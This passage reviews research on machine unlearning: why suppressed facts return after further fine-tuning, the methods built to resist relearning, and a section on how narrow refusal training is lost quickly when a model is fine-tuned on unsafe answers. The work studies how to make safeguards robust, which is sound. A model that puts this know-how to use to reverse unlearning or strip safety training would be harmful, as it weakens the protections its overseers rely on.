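A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link two entities by a relation, such as "Warsaw, capital of, Poland". An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a vector, or list of numbers. TransE, one of three such models in the study, treats a fact as plausible if the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector.

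An unlearning method can make a model forget that Warsaw is the capital of Poland by moving the vectors for Warsaw and Poland. But the model also uses Warsaw's vector for every other fact about Warsaw, and moving it makes those facts fit less well. Further training on them pulls the vector back, which makes the deleted fact plausible again.

Fazel and colleagues used two existing methods, GraphDPO and ZeroFisher, to make models unlearn 10% of the facts in each of two public graphs. They then trained the models for 20 epochs on true facts, both retained and new, but on none of the deleted ones. To test a deleted fact, they hid one of its entities and had the model rank candidates for it. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1.

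A model that never saw the deleted facts also improves on them during this training, because facts in a graph help to predict one another. The researchers therefore gave the same training to a retrained reference and subtracted its gain. With M for the mean reciprocal rank on the deleted facts,

leakage = (M_after − M_before in the unlearned model) − (M_after − M_before in the retrained reference)

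On FB15k-237, a graph of 14,541 entities, the extra training raised the score of the TransE model unlearned with GraphDPO by 0.079 and the reference's score by 0.035, so the leakage was 0.044. That is 76% of the gap between the original model's score and the reference's before the extra training, which measures the knowledge that the deletion should have removed. ZeroFisher's leakage averaged 0.074 but varied widely, because the method had barely removed the facts in some runs and had removed too much in others.

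To find which weights caused the rise, the researchers built hybrid models. They took the vectors for entities in deleted facts from the model after the extra training and all other weights from the model before it. These hybrids reproduced 95% to 105% of the rise. Hybrids that took only the relation vectors from after the extra training reproduced at most 5.4% of it in the unlearned models.

The hybrids show where the facts return, but they don't show that repair causes the return. The same entity vectors also accounted for the rise in the retrained reference, which had no suppression to undo.

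Fine-tuning can bring back suppressed knowledge without repeating anything the model already knew. When the training data consisted only of 6,000 facts that no model had seen, GraphDPO still showed 68% of its usual leakage.

### How much of a suppression survives

Fazel and colleagues predict the return with the tangent kernel, which measures how far training on one example moves a model's output on another. After one small training step on fact A, the score of fact B changes roughly in proportion to the inner product of the two facts' gradients. This product is large when both facts have large gradients of the same sign on the same weights. Hinton and Plaut's cosine of 0.25 between random pairs is a similar quantity. In a knowledge-graph embedding, the kernel is zero for any two facts that share neither an entity nor a relation.

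Over many small steps, the same rule leads to a simple formula. Call the change that suppression made to the weights the edit, and split it into perpendicular directions. Each direction has a strength λ, which is large if moving the weights that way strongly changes the scores of the facts in the later training. At learning rate η, each step removes a fraction ηλ of what remains of the edit in that direction. After T steps, the share of the edit that survives is approximately

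σ / (λ + σ), with σ = 1/(ηT)

This is the survival filter. The table applies it to a strong and a weak direction at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Training steps | σ | Edit surviving at λ = 9 | Edit surviving at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 9% |

The exact surviving share is (1 − ηλ)^T, which is somewhat smaller than the filter's estimate. In the weak direction, for example, 37% of the edit is left after 1,000 steps, not 50%. The filter's estimate of the reversed share is within a factor of two of the exact value.

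Suppose the two directions contributed equally to hiding a fact. Under the filter, training would restore about 50% of the lost score after 100 steps, 74% after 1,000 and 95% after 10,000. Recovery is fast at first and then slow, but the score never falls, because more training can only shrink what is left of the edit. Later training doesn't affect a direction with λ = 0, so the suppression along it remains in full.

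One exception is a fact that part of the edit happened to help. Training removes that help too, so the fact's score can fall once the harmful parts are gone. An edit that follows the gradient of a fact's own score has no part that helps that fact. Editing thousands of facts at once may accidentally help some of them, but this would have to happen across much of the forget set for its average score to fall.

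The linear account therefore explains the rise of a recovery curve better than its later fall. A peak would need a second, slower process that damages the old facts as training continues, such as the erosion that Palit and colleagues measured.

The filter is also only a rough guide to real training. It assumes plain gradient descent on a squared error with constant gradients, while the experiments used the Adam optimiser and a ranking loss. For 1,000 deleted facts in one TransE run, the recovery predicted by a version of this account had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual recovery, but a rank correlation of only 0.21. The prediction did separate the extremes, with scores improving by an average of 0.459 for the fifth of facts with the highest predicted recovery and 0.003 for the fifth with the lowest.

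### Leakage at its peak

Fazel and colleagues report each method's leakage at the epoch where it peaked, using whichever of 48 training configurations had made that method leak most. These figures don't show any later decline, and neither do Deeb and Roger's best-checkpoint results.

With RotatE, another of the three embedding models, ZeroFisher's leakage peaked within the first five epochs, while GraphDPO's kept rising until the last few. Leakage is the unlearned model's gain minus the retrained reference's gain, so it can fall after a peak even if the deleted facts haven't faded, because the unlearned model may level off while the reference is still improving.

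Extending one TransE run from 20 to 40 epochs raised GraphDPO's peak leakage only from 0.0402 to 0.0412 and left ZeroFisher's unchanged. These peaks can't show whether leakage fell later in the run, because a later fall wouldn't lower the maximum.

### Edits that later training leaves alone

If repair causes the return, an unlearning method should work better if it disturbs retained facts less and places its edit where later training has little effect. Fazel and colleagues' method, Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning (KAU), does both. At each step, it samples facts that later training might contain, including plausible stand-ins for facts the model hasn't seen. It calculates how training on them would move the entity vectors, then adjusts the vectors so that the deleted facts score badly both before and after that move. A separate penalty discourages changes to the scores of retained facts.

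KAU's leakage was 46% to 63% lower than GraphDPO's on FB15k-237, depending on the embedding model, and 50% to 82% lower on a larger graph. KAU also did less damage to retained facts. On FB15k-237 with TransE, the mean reciprocal rank of retained facts after unlearning was 0.28 with KAU, 0.26 with GraphDPO and 0.23 with ZeroFisher. Leakage was lowest with KAU and highest with ZeroFisher. But KAU didn't stop suppressed knowledge from returning, since its leakage in that test was still 37% of the knowledge it should have removed.

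Removing parts of KAU gives better evidence for the repair mechanism than comparing three different methods. In a set of TransE runs with similar depths of forgetting, the full method leaked 0.011. Leakage was 0.016 without the penalty for disturbing retained facts and 0.025 without the prediction of later training. Disturbing more retained knowledge therefore led to more recovery.

### Repair in language models

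Training a language model on retained material can bring suppressed knowledge back, as it can in image classifiers, even though a language model has no separate vector for each entity. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made two Llama 3.2 models unlearn some of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned the models only on the retain set. They measured utility, a combined score for abilities the model should keep, and extraction strength, which reflects how much of a forgotten answer the model can still complete. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed each score.

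| Unlearning method | Utility, 1B model | Extraction strength, 1B model | Utility, 3B model | Extraction strength, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Gradient ascent | +0.399 | +0.198 | +0.287 | +0.211 |
| GradDiff | +0.104 | +0.134 | +0.074 | +0.184 |
| NPO | +0.116 | +0.089 | +0.002 | +0.026 |
| RMU | +0.041 | +0.307 | 0.000 | +0.068 |

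The retrained references hardly changed, so the forgotten answers didn't come from the retain set. The larger model's results fit the repair account well. It regained little of the suppressed material after NPO and RMU, which had left its utility almost intact. It regained much more after gradient ascent and GradDiff, which had damaged its utility more.

The smaller model fits the repair explanation less well, because it recovered most after RMU even though RMU had reduced its utility the least. The utility score may not reflect disturbances that are still large enough to drive training, but someone would have to measure them before this result could count as evidence for repair.

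In these networks, a weight's gradient also depends on how strongly the training text activates the weight's input. If the text never activates that input, the gradient is zero and an edit to the weight survives, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the survival filter. Chen and colleagues used this to design a method that zeroes weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. With this method, extraction strength in the smaller model rose only from 0.055 to 0.079 after fine-tuning on the retain set.

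That resistance came with a large loss of utility. The model scored 0.384 after unlearning and 0.464 after fine-tuning, compared with about 0.6 for the retrained reference. Perhaps few weights serve only the forgotten material, and Fazel and colleagues argue that there are none in the case of knowledge graphs, because the deleted facts share their entities with retained ones.

### Recovery along the path of the erasure

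Kodama and colleagues used two-layer networks small enough that they could look for repair in the weights themselves. Each network learned to recognise several logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers erased one clause, then fine-tuned the network only on examples of the others. They counted the clause as recovered once the network recognised it in 80% of test cases.

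One of the erasure methods, the task vector, trains a copy of the network harder on the clause and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The clause returned within 60 epochs in 83% of runs after this erasure, with a median of 14 epochs, and in 46% after gradient ascent. When the erased clause shared inputs with the others, the rates rose to 100% for the task vector and 83% for gradient ascent, as one would expect if the return depends on shared weights.

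Distillation, by contrast, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. The suppressed clause never returned when the clauses had separate inputs, and it returned in 6% of runs when they shared some inputs. The new network had never learned the clause, so it had no old encoding to restore.

Kodama and colleagues compared the change that fine-tuning made at each neuron with the change that would have restored the original weights. The parallel fraction is the part of the fine-tuning change that lies along the restoring change, divided by the total length of the fine-tuning change. For the erased clause's weights, it averaged 0.99 to 1.00 after task-vector erasure and 0.98 to 0.99 after gradient ascent, even though the fine-tuning examples came from unrelated clauses.

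Each comparison involves one weight per clause input, so between four and eight weights. Drift in a random direction would give an average fraction of about 0.42 with four weights and 0.29 with eight. The measured fractions are far above these averages.

Symmetry may explain some of the alignment. All the inputs of a clause play the same role, so erasure tends to lower their weights together and fine-tuning tends to raise them together, along the same line. A large language model has no such simple symmetry, so its weights may return less directly to their earlier values.

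### What the new data must share

Fine-tuning can undo a suppression only if the new data overlaps with what the suppression disturbed. In language models, this overlap may be in wording. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, new data with a shared sentence form could revive suppressed names, but data with a shared topic could not.

In earlier work, the BLUR benchmark ranked fine-tuning texts by how closely they related to the forgotten material, and reported that the closest texts brought back the most. But it tested models after one pass through datasets of different sizes, so some models had taken more training steps than others. Recovery also fluctuated, and sometimes peaked in the middle of a run. In a WMDP test after unlearning with NPO, recovery from general biology text overtook recovery from more closely related text after two steps.

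When Yoon and colleagues corrected for both problems, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared in the comparison that included the Harry Potter filler text.

Their gradient measurements link this result to the tangent kernel. In the unlearned models, questions of the same form as the forgotten questions produced gradients much closer to theirs than facts about the same authors did. Training on questions of the same form therefore moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions.

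Ordinary fine-tuning seems to undo the suppression because unlearning had mostly suppressed a stock phrase. Many of the forgotten answers began with words such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on those words more than on the name that followed. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restored the phrase, and the suppressed name came back after it. Fine-tuning a retrained model on the same data for 47 steps brought back no names, so the new data did not supply the answers.

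Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation by rephrasing the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss then rose about equally on the phrases and the names. After 50 steps of this unlearning, questions of the same form no longer revived any names. The rephrasing also preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, with an average score of 0.31 on the retain set, compared with 0.16 without it. The model therefore had less to repair, which may partly explain why the names did not return.

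The knowledge-graph results seem to show the opposite. Deleted facts in the graphs returned through their entities, with little contribution from relations. In graph terms, facts about the same author share an entity with the suppressed fact, and questions of the same form share a relation. The two results are compatible if facts return through whatever the suppression damaged, since KAU moves only entity vectors, while gradient ascent on uniform questions mostly damaged a phrase. GraphDPO fits this explanation less well because it also edits relation vectors, yet they contributed little to the return.

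### Why narrow safety training is easier to reverse

Variety in the suppression data also affects how the model behaves. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for how later fine-tuning changes the probability that a model gives a safe answer. Each training step raises the probability of the words in the data and lowers the probability of the words the model currently predicts. They call the effect of the first change the driving force and the effect of the second the rebound force.

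In the simplest version of the equation, with *p* for the probability of a safe answer, the rebound force is

−pA + (1 − p)B

Here A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words in safe answers, and B is the same sum for unsafe answers. The sum is 1 if only one word is possible and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and B is 0.1. If every safe answer starts with the same word, the force on the first word is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe answers start with ten equally likely words, the force is −0.08. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose it faster than a model that refuses in many ways.

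Huang and colleagues tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each, then fine-tuned the models either on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions unrelated to safety. In both cases, models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. The results agree with the equation but don't confirm its details, because the researchers could not measure the two forces in models of this size.

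The simple equation doesn't predict a peak either. The rebound force is zero when pA equals (1 − p)B. This balance depends on how varied the two kinds of answer are, not on how the model behaved before safety training. As long as A, B and the driving force stay constant, *p* moves towards a fixed level without reversing. The full equation allows these quantities to change during training, but it assumes limited fine-tuning and a fairly stable tangent kernel, and long runs may violate both assumptions.

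Safety training leaves traces even after fine-tuning reverses it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on unsafe answers until their safety scores fell roughly to their level before safety training, then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round of safety training had lasted, the faster the models became safe again. Fine-tuning that revives an unsafe behaviour can therefore leave the safe behaviour suppressed but easy to restore.

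## How fast is the underlying knowledge itself lost?

The erosion that Palit and colleagues measured is one slow process that could lower a recovery curve after its peak. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports another, which comes from random variation between training steps, and measures how its speed depends on the learning rate.

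### Two speeds in an artificial grammar

Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented language, so they knew exactly what knowledge the models could lose. Each sequence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, then further rules replace each of those with a pair, and four rounds produce 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol could be replaced by any of six pairs, which are synonyms because they differ in form but stand for the same symbol.

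After pretraining, the researchers deleted three of the six rules for each symbol and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. The training didn't penalise the deleted rules, so any loss was ordinary forgetting in a toy model, not deliberate unlearning. Fine-tuning ran for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining.

The researchers tested the network's output by generating sequences with it and counting how often it used a deleted rule. To test its representations, they replaced part of a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the network's activations for the two versions, which nearly match if the network still represents the two forms as equivalent. They then trained a linear classifier to identify hidden symbols from the activations, using only sequences with kept rules, and tested it on sequences with deleted rules. They also measured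 how well the network predicted the last token when the earlier tokens used deleted rules.

The share of deleted rules in the output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero, but the representations stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps. When they decayed, predictions from contexts with deleted rules got worse at about the same time.

Prompting didn't bring the deleted rules back. When prompted with the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, the network still used kept rules almost everywhere within the second half. Much later in fine-tuning, the rule joining the two halves was more often a deleted one, because the network could no longer identify the symbol behind the first half. It produced mostly invalid combinations and, by chance, some deleted ones. A score for suppressed behaviour can therefore rise because knowledge is being lost, not recovered.

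### Why the learning rate affects them differently

Luo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, it moves about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the movement cancels out and the typical displacement is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

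t = D/η for a consistent push

t = (D/η)² for accumulated noise

For example, with η = 0.0001 and D = 0.01, a consistent push takes 100 steps and noise takes 10,000. Halving the learning rate raises these to 200 and 40,000 steps.

Runs at learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003 matched this prediction. The time taken to suppress the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, while the time taken for their representations to decay was proportional to 1/η². Raising the learning rate tenfold across this range therefore makes suppression ten times faster and decay a hundred times faster.

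The researchers also tried a loss function that stopped lowering a token's probability once it was very low. The share of deleted rules in the output then levelled off at a small value, but the rules' representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression therefore did not cause the decay.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish to a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps this took was inversely proportional to the rate. Lower rates also preserved more English, with diminishing returns. Accumulated noise would produce this pattern. Over a run whose length is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, noise moves the weights by an amount proportional to √η, so a lower rate reduces this movement but not the forgetting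 caused by the average gradient. However, Marek and colleagues measured the loss on English text, not the representations.

Weight decay speeds up the slow process. It shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay, so the weights move away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) steps. Luo and colleagues found that when this time was shorter than the time the noise needed, the representations were lost after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Weight decay probably matters little in ordinary fine-tuning, because 1/(ηλ) is a million steps at η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1.

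A weak pull towards the pretrained weights instead delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough one kept the classifier's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor the pull changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output.

### The same pattern in real text

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-weight model pretrained on documents that switched between English and French from sentence to sentence. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped generating French. They also compared its activations for French sentences with its activations for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing its ability to represent the meaning of French.

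They then restarted bilingual training from several checkpoints. From step 100, French returned almost immediately to its original level. From checkpoints at step 1,000 or later, relearning French took almost as long as learning it took for a model that had only seen English. The slow process had therefore removed most of the benefit of knowing French within 1,000 steps, and many relearning experiments run longer than that. An English–Turkish version showed a similar gap between output and representation.

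The model here was small and lost an entire language, so the timing may be very different when a large model loses a few facts. The researchers varied the learning rate only in the artificial grammar, so the 1/η² relationship is untested on real text. In larger code models fine-tuned to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, they saw the two timescales only "in limited cases".

### What two rates would do to a recovery curve

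Suppose later fine-tuning quickly restores suppressed knowledge while noise slowly damages it. As an illustration, let normalised recovery be

R(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−t/50)) − 0.5(1 − e^(−t/1000))

The first term is a return towards 0.8 with a time constant of 50 steps, and the second is a loss of up to 0.5 with a time constant of 1,000. These numbers are invented. The curve peaks where the two rates are equal, which is at

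t = ln 32 / (1/50 − 1/1000) ≈ 182

Recovery peaks at 0.70, falls to 0.37 by step 2,000, and tends towards 0.30. The table shows what happens at other learning rates if the fast time is proportional to 1/η and the slow time to 1/η².

| Learning rate | Fast time (steps) | Slow time (steps) | Step of peak | Peak recovery | Recovery at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 25 | 250 | 77 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
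| Original | 50 | 1,000 | 182 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Halved | 100 | 4,000 | 427 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Quartered | 200 | 16,000 | 983 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

A lower learning rate makes the peak later and higher, because less damage has built up by the time the knowledge returns. It also delays the fall much more than the rise. At a quarter of the original rate, a run of 2,000 steps would look almost like a plateau.

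The illustration assumes that the scalings Luo and colleagues measured also apply to recovery, which nobody has shown. The fast process they measured was a behaviour disappearing, not returning. The 1/η scaling is still plausible for recovery, because a consistent gradient would drive recovery too.

The slow term is less certain. The noise explanation requires that the average gradient not change the old representations. Fine-tuning on the forget set would violate this condition because it keeps reinforcing the knowledge. New data that conflict with the old knowledge would also violate it, and could damage the representations much faster than noise does.

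To test whether noise causes the fall, experimenters can repeat a run at half the learning rate. The fall should take about four times as many steps if noise causes it, but about twice as many if the average gradient does, as when a model overfits or learns conflicting facts.

### Testing whether the knowledge is hidden or erased

A round of retraining can show whether a fall after the peak is a loss of knowledge or only of access, and savings put a number on the answer. The experimenter takes a checkpoint from after the peak, restarts relearning with a fixed recipe and a fresh optimiser, and counts the updates needed to reach a chosen accuracy. A model that never had the knowledge goes through the same later fine-tuning and then the same relearning. Savings are then

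1 − (updates for the checkpoint) / (updates for the model that never had the knowledge)

For example, suppose the comparison model needs 200 updates and a checkpoint at the peak needs 40, which gives savings of 80%. If a checkpoint long after the peak needs 50, savings are still 75%, so the fall was mostly a loss of access. If it needs 190, savings are only 5%, so the knowledge is nearly erased.

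The comparison model should differ from the model under test only in the knowledge being tested. In the bilingual experiment, the model trained only on English learned French faster than a randomly initialised one. Using the random model for comparison would have made general knowledge of language look like surviving knowledge of French.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares a model whose knowledge was deliberately suppressed with one that never had it. The researchers took a model trained on English and Korean and suppressed its Korean by training it to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen any. The two models ended up behaving almost identically, but when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the suppressed model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained to reproduce the same outputs learned Korean about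 as slowly as the model that had never seen it, so the suppressed model's advantage came from what remained in its original weights.

Lee and colleagues also removed part of this advantage on purpose. They shrank an unlearned model's weights, added random noise, and then trained the damaged model to reproduce its earlier outputs. More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but required more computation to repair.

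Relearning can slow down even when representations haven't decayed. In the artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues restarted training on the full set of rules from different points in fine-tuning. The longer fine-tuning had run, the longer the deleted rules took to return. Relearning began to slow while the classifier could still identify the hidden symbols almost perfectly, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and relearning had to undo that as well.

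At intermediate checkpoints, the network relearned the rules at the upper three of the four levels faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. At the last checkpoint, this was true only of the top level, and the rules at the other three levels took longer to learn than from random weights. These results come from a single run.

A lack of savings is therefore weak evidence of erasure, because strong suppression can outweigh the help from surviving traces. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) found a similar range of outcomes after deliberate unlearning. They made image classifiers forget one class, then fine-tuned them on five images of it until accuracy on that class reached 90%. They compared four unlearning methods with ten networks retrained without the class.

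| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

In the successful runs, savings were 20–48% for SSD and 64–69% for POUR-D. SCRUB's apparent savings of about 90% mean little, because those networks no longer recognised any other class. The Amnesiac networks did worse than most of those that had never seen the class, which could be because the knowledge was erased or because something hindered relearning.

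Yong and colleagues began relearning right after unlearning, so they don't show how savings change during later fine-tuning. Experiments on ordinary forgetting provide more evidence about that.

### Savings in robots, speech models and single facts

The largest savings in retraining steps come from an experiment in robot control. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and then retrained them on one they had largely forgotten. A large pretrained model regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the steps it had first needed. A small model trained from scratch needed 33% to 187%, depending on the set of tasks. Pretraining may make knowledge more durable, but the experiment had no comparison model that had never learned the task, so the large model might instead have become faster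 at learning any similar task.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used a better control. The researchers trained speech-recognition models on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. After 4,000 French updates, the models predicted German words little better from real audio than from shuffled audio. But when later retrained on German, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so most of the benefit came from having learned German in particular, rather than from having learned any language before French.

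The traces were mainly in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers, which process basic features of sound. Swapping these layers with those of a French-only model reduced the relearning advantage more than swapping later layers. The models' internal similarity to German-trained models stopped falling after about 15,000 updates of French, although the learning rate stayed high. We would expect it to keep falling under steady drift alone. The similarity may have persisted because French uses many of the same sound features as German, so training on French keeps them in place.

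Savings for a single fact are harder to measure, because a model may relearn the fact faster simply from having seen the name or the answer before. Zhou controlled for this with a comparison model that had seen the names and answers, but never paired. Zhou also taught a third model a wrong answer to each question, to test whether practice with the question was enough to speed up relearning, and rotated the facts so that each was tested in all three roles.

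At step 100 of the later training, models that had learned a fact gained more from early retraining than models that had seen its parts separately. The difference was 0.177 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.19. Models that had learned a wrong answer showed no such advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result.

The saving of about 18% is only 0.7 of an update, because the model needed fewer than four updates to learn a new fact. The models that had learned the facts also answered somewhat better before retraining, but the savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

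O'Neill and colleagues found traces of lost facts without retraining the model. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, using repeated statements. In 54 cases the model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, but the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it.

Zhou's savings held steady up to step 250 but were slightly lower at step 400, where the advantage was 0.158. That is still positive on average, but it was clearly above zero in only two of three training runs. This could be the start of a slow loss, but the runs are too few and too short to confirm it.

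## What do distance and connectivity between models predict?

Measuring savings takes an extra training run for every checkpoint. It would take much less compute to judge from an unlearned model's weights whether suppressed knowledge is likely to return. Some researchers have measured how far unlearning moved the weights, or which weights it changed. Others have examined the loss of models whose weights lie near those of the unlearned model, or between those and the original model's.

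### Paths and barriers

A loss landscape gives the loss for every possible setting of a model's weights. For a model with two weights, it would be a surface whose height is the loss. Real models have far too many weights to plot, so researchers examine slices of the landscape, most often the straight line between two models. If models A and B have weights θ_A and θ_B, the point a fraction *s* of the way from A to B is

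θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B

This mixture is also a model, and anyone with both sets of weights can test it. The loss barrier is the largest excess of the loss on the line over the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over s of [L(θ(s)) − (1 − s)L(θ_A) − sL(θ_B)]

Suppose the losses at the ends are 0.20 and 0.30 and the loss at the midpoint is 0.65. The midpoint loss exceeds the average of the ends, 0.25, by 0.40. The barrier is at least 0.40, since the excess could be larger elsewhere on the line.

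Barrier heights from different papers are not always comparable, because papers measure them from different baselines. *FreeMOCA* (2026) measures from the weighted average of the two ends, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) from the plain average. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* measures from the worse end, which would give 0.35 at the midpoint in this example.

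Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Mode connectivity in general requires only some path of low loss, which may curve around a barrier. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity usually requires either that the models shared the early part of their training or that the neurons of one have been rearranged to match the other. An unlearned model shares all of its earlier training with the original, so we should expect a low barrier between them unless the unlearning was drastic.

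### Forgotten pictures in image classifiers

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance and connectivity predict relearning after deliberate unlearning. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain, so they could compare the unlearned models with a retrained one.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then made it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. They chose atypical pictures because a network will usually classify an ordinary aeroplane correctly even if it never trained on that picture. They then fine-tuned the network for ten epochs on the retain set, sometimes adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, and tested it on the other 400.

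Fine-tuning without any of the forgotten pictures raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 100% after several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling. The retrained reference stayed just below 50%, so the unlearned networks did not learn the answers from the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but a gap of 50 points on 400 pictures is far too large to be sampling noise. After SCRUB, fine-tuning on the retain set also restored somewhat more accuracy than fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kinds. That fits the repair account, since the network had already learned the retained pictures.

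The methods that failed moved the weights only a short distance from the original model. Two methods that fine-tune on the retain set while penalising large weights moved them further and resisted better. Connectivity showed a similar pattern. Accuracy stayed high along the line from the original model to the one unlearned with SCRUB, but dropped along the lines from the original to the retrained reference and to the models from the two more resistant methods. Siddiqui and colleagues compare the methods by eye and give no correlation coefficient.

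Three methods were then designed to increase the separation from the original model. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint of the line between the new weights and the original ones.

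The two distance-based methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones. After Weight Distortion, fine-tuning on the retain set raised forget-set accuracy only from 45.8% to 58.6%. If the original accuracy was 100%, normalised recovery was 0.24. The barrier method did less well on CIFAR-10 despite producing a large barrier, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider distance the more reliable predictor.

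This resistance came with lower accuracy. Weight Distortion left test accuracy at 86.0%, compared with almost 94% for a barely altered network, and later fine-tuning raised it only to 89.6%. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when used with the same settings on a network twice as large. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a more extreme version of this idea, repeatedly blending the model's weights with random ones. After enough repetitions, the network is effectively untrained.

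### Did these classifiers peak?

The main scores would not show an earlier peak, because each one averages only the last 50 steps of a run. Siddiqui and colleagues also plot forget-set accuracy over all ten epochs, about 3,900 steps. They note that more training hardly affected the most resistant models, and they don't mention a peak.

They also ran one experiment for 300 epochs, thirty times as long as the others. At the end, models unlearned with SCRUB and two other methods still classified nearly all the forgotten pictures correctly, so the recovered knowledge had lasted. However, the learning rate was low, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a low rate would greatly delay any loss caused by noise.

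Forget-set accuracy did fall in one test, which used the higher-resolution Imagenette images. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

| Model | Forget set before (%) | Forget set after (%) | Test set before (%) | Test set after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 67.5 | 63.5 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
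| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

When training continued after Weight Dist Reg unlearning, forget-set accuracy fell by 10.5 points while test accuracy rose slightly, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. The unlearning had left forget-set accuracy well above the reference's, and later training removed some of what remained, so this isn't a case of knowledge returning and then fading. The four starting scores are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests a test of only 77 pictures. The fall would then be about eight pictures, compared with about three for the reference under the same training.

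### Distance without direction

Chen and colleagues, in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that distance counts every change to the weights, including those unrelated to the forgotten material. They added random noise to a large share of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B. The noisy model lay 404 units from the original, almost as far as a model they had unlearned by pruning (443). Yet it still answered 56.2% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly, against 58.3% originally. Later fine-tuning recovered no knowledge because the noise had removed almost none, but a predictor based on distance would count this as strong resistance.

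This experiment shows that distance alone is not enough, but it doesn't test Weight Distortion, which trains for a long time on the retain set after adding the noise. Lee and colleagues made unlearning in language models harder to reverse by damaging and then repairing the model in a similar way.

Chen and colleagues' results on TOFU are a more direct challenge. The table shows Llama 3.2 1B models that had unlearned 10% of the invented authors. The last column gives the rise in extraction strength after one epoch of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together.

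| Model | Distance from original | Alignment gap (× 100) | Utility before relearning | Rise in extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 3.3 | – | 0.593 | 0.010 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.577 | 0.644 |
| GradDiff | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.442 | 0.430 |
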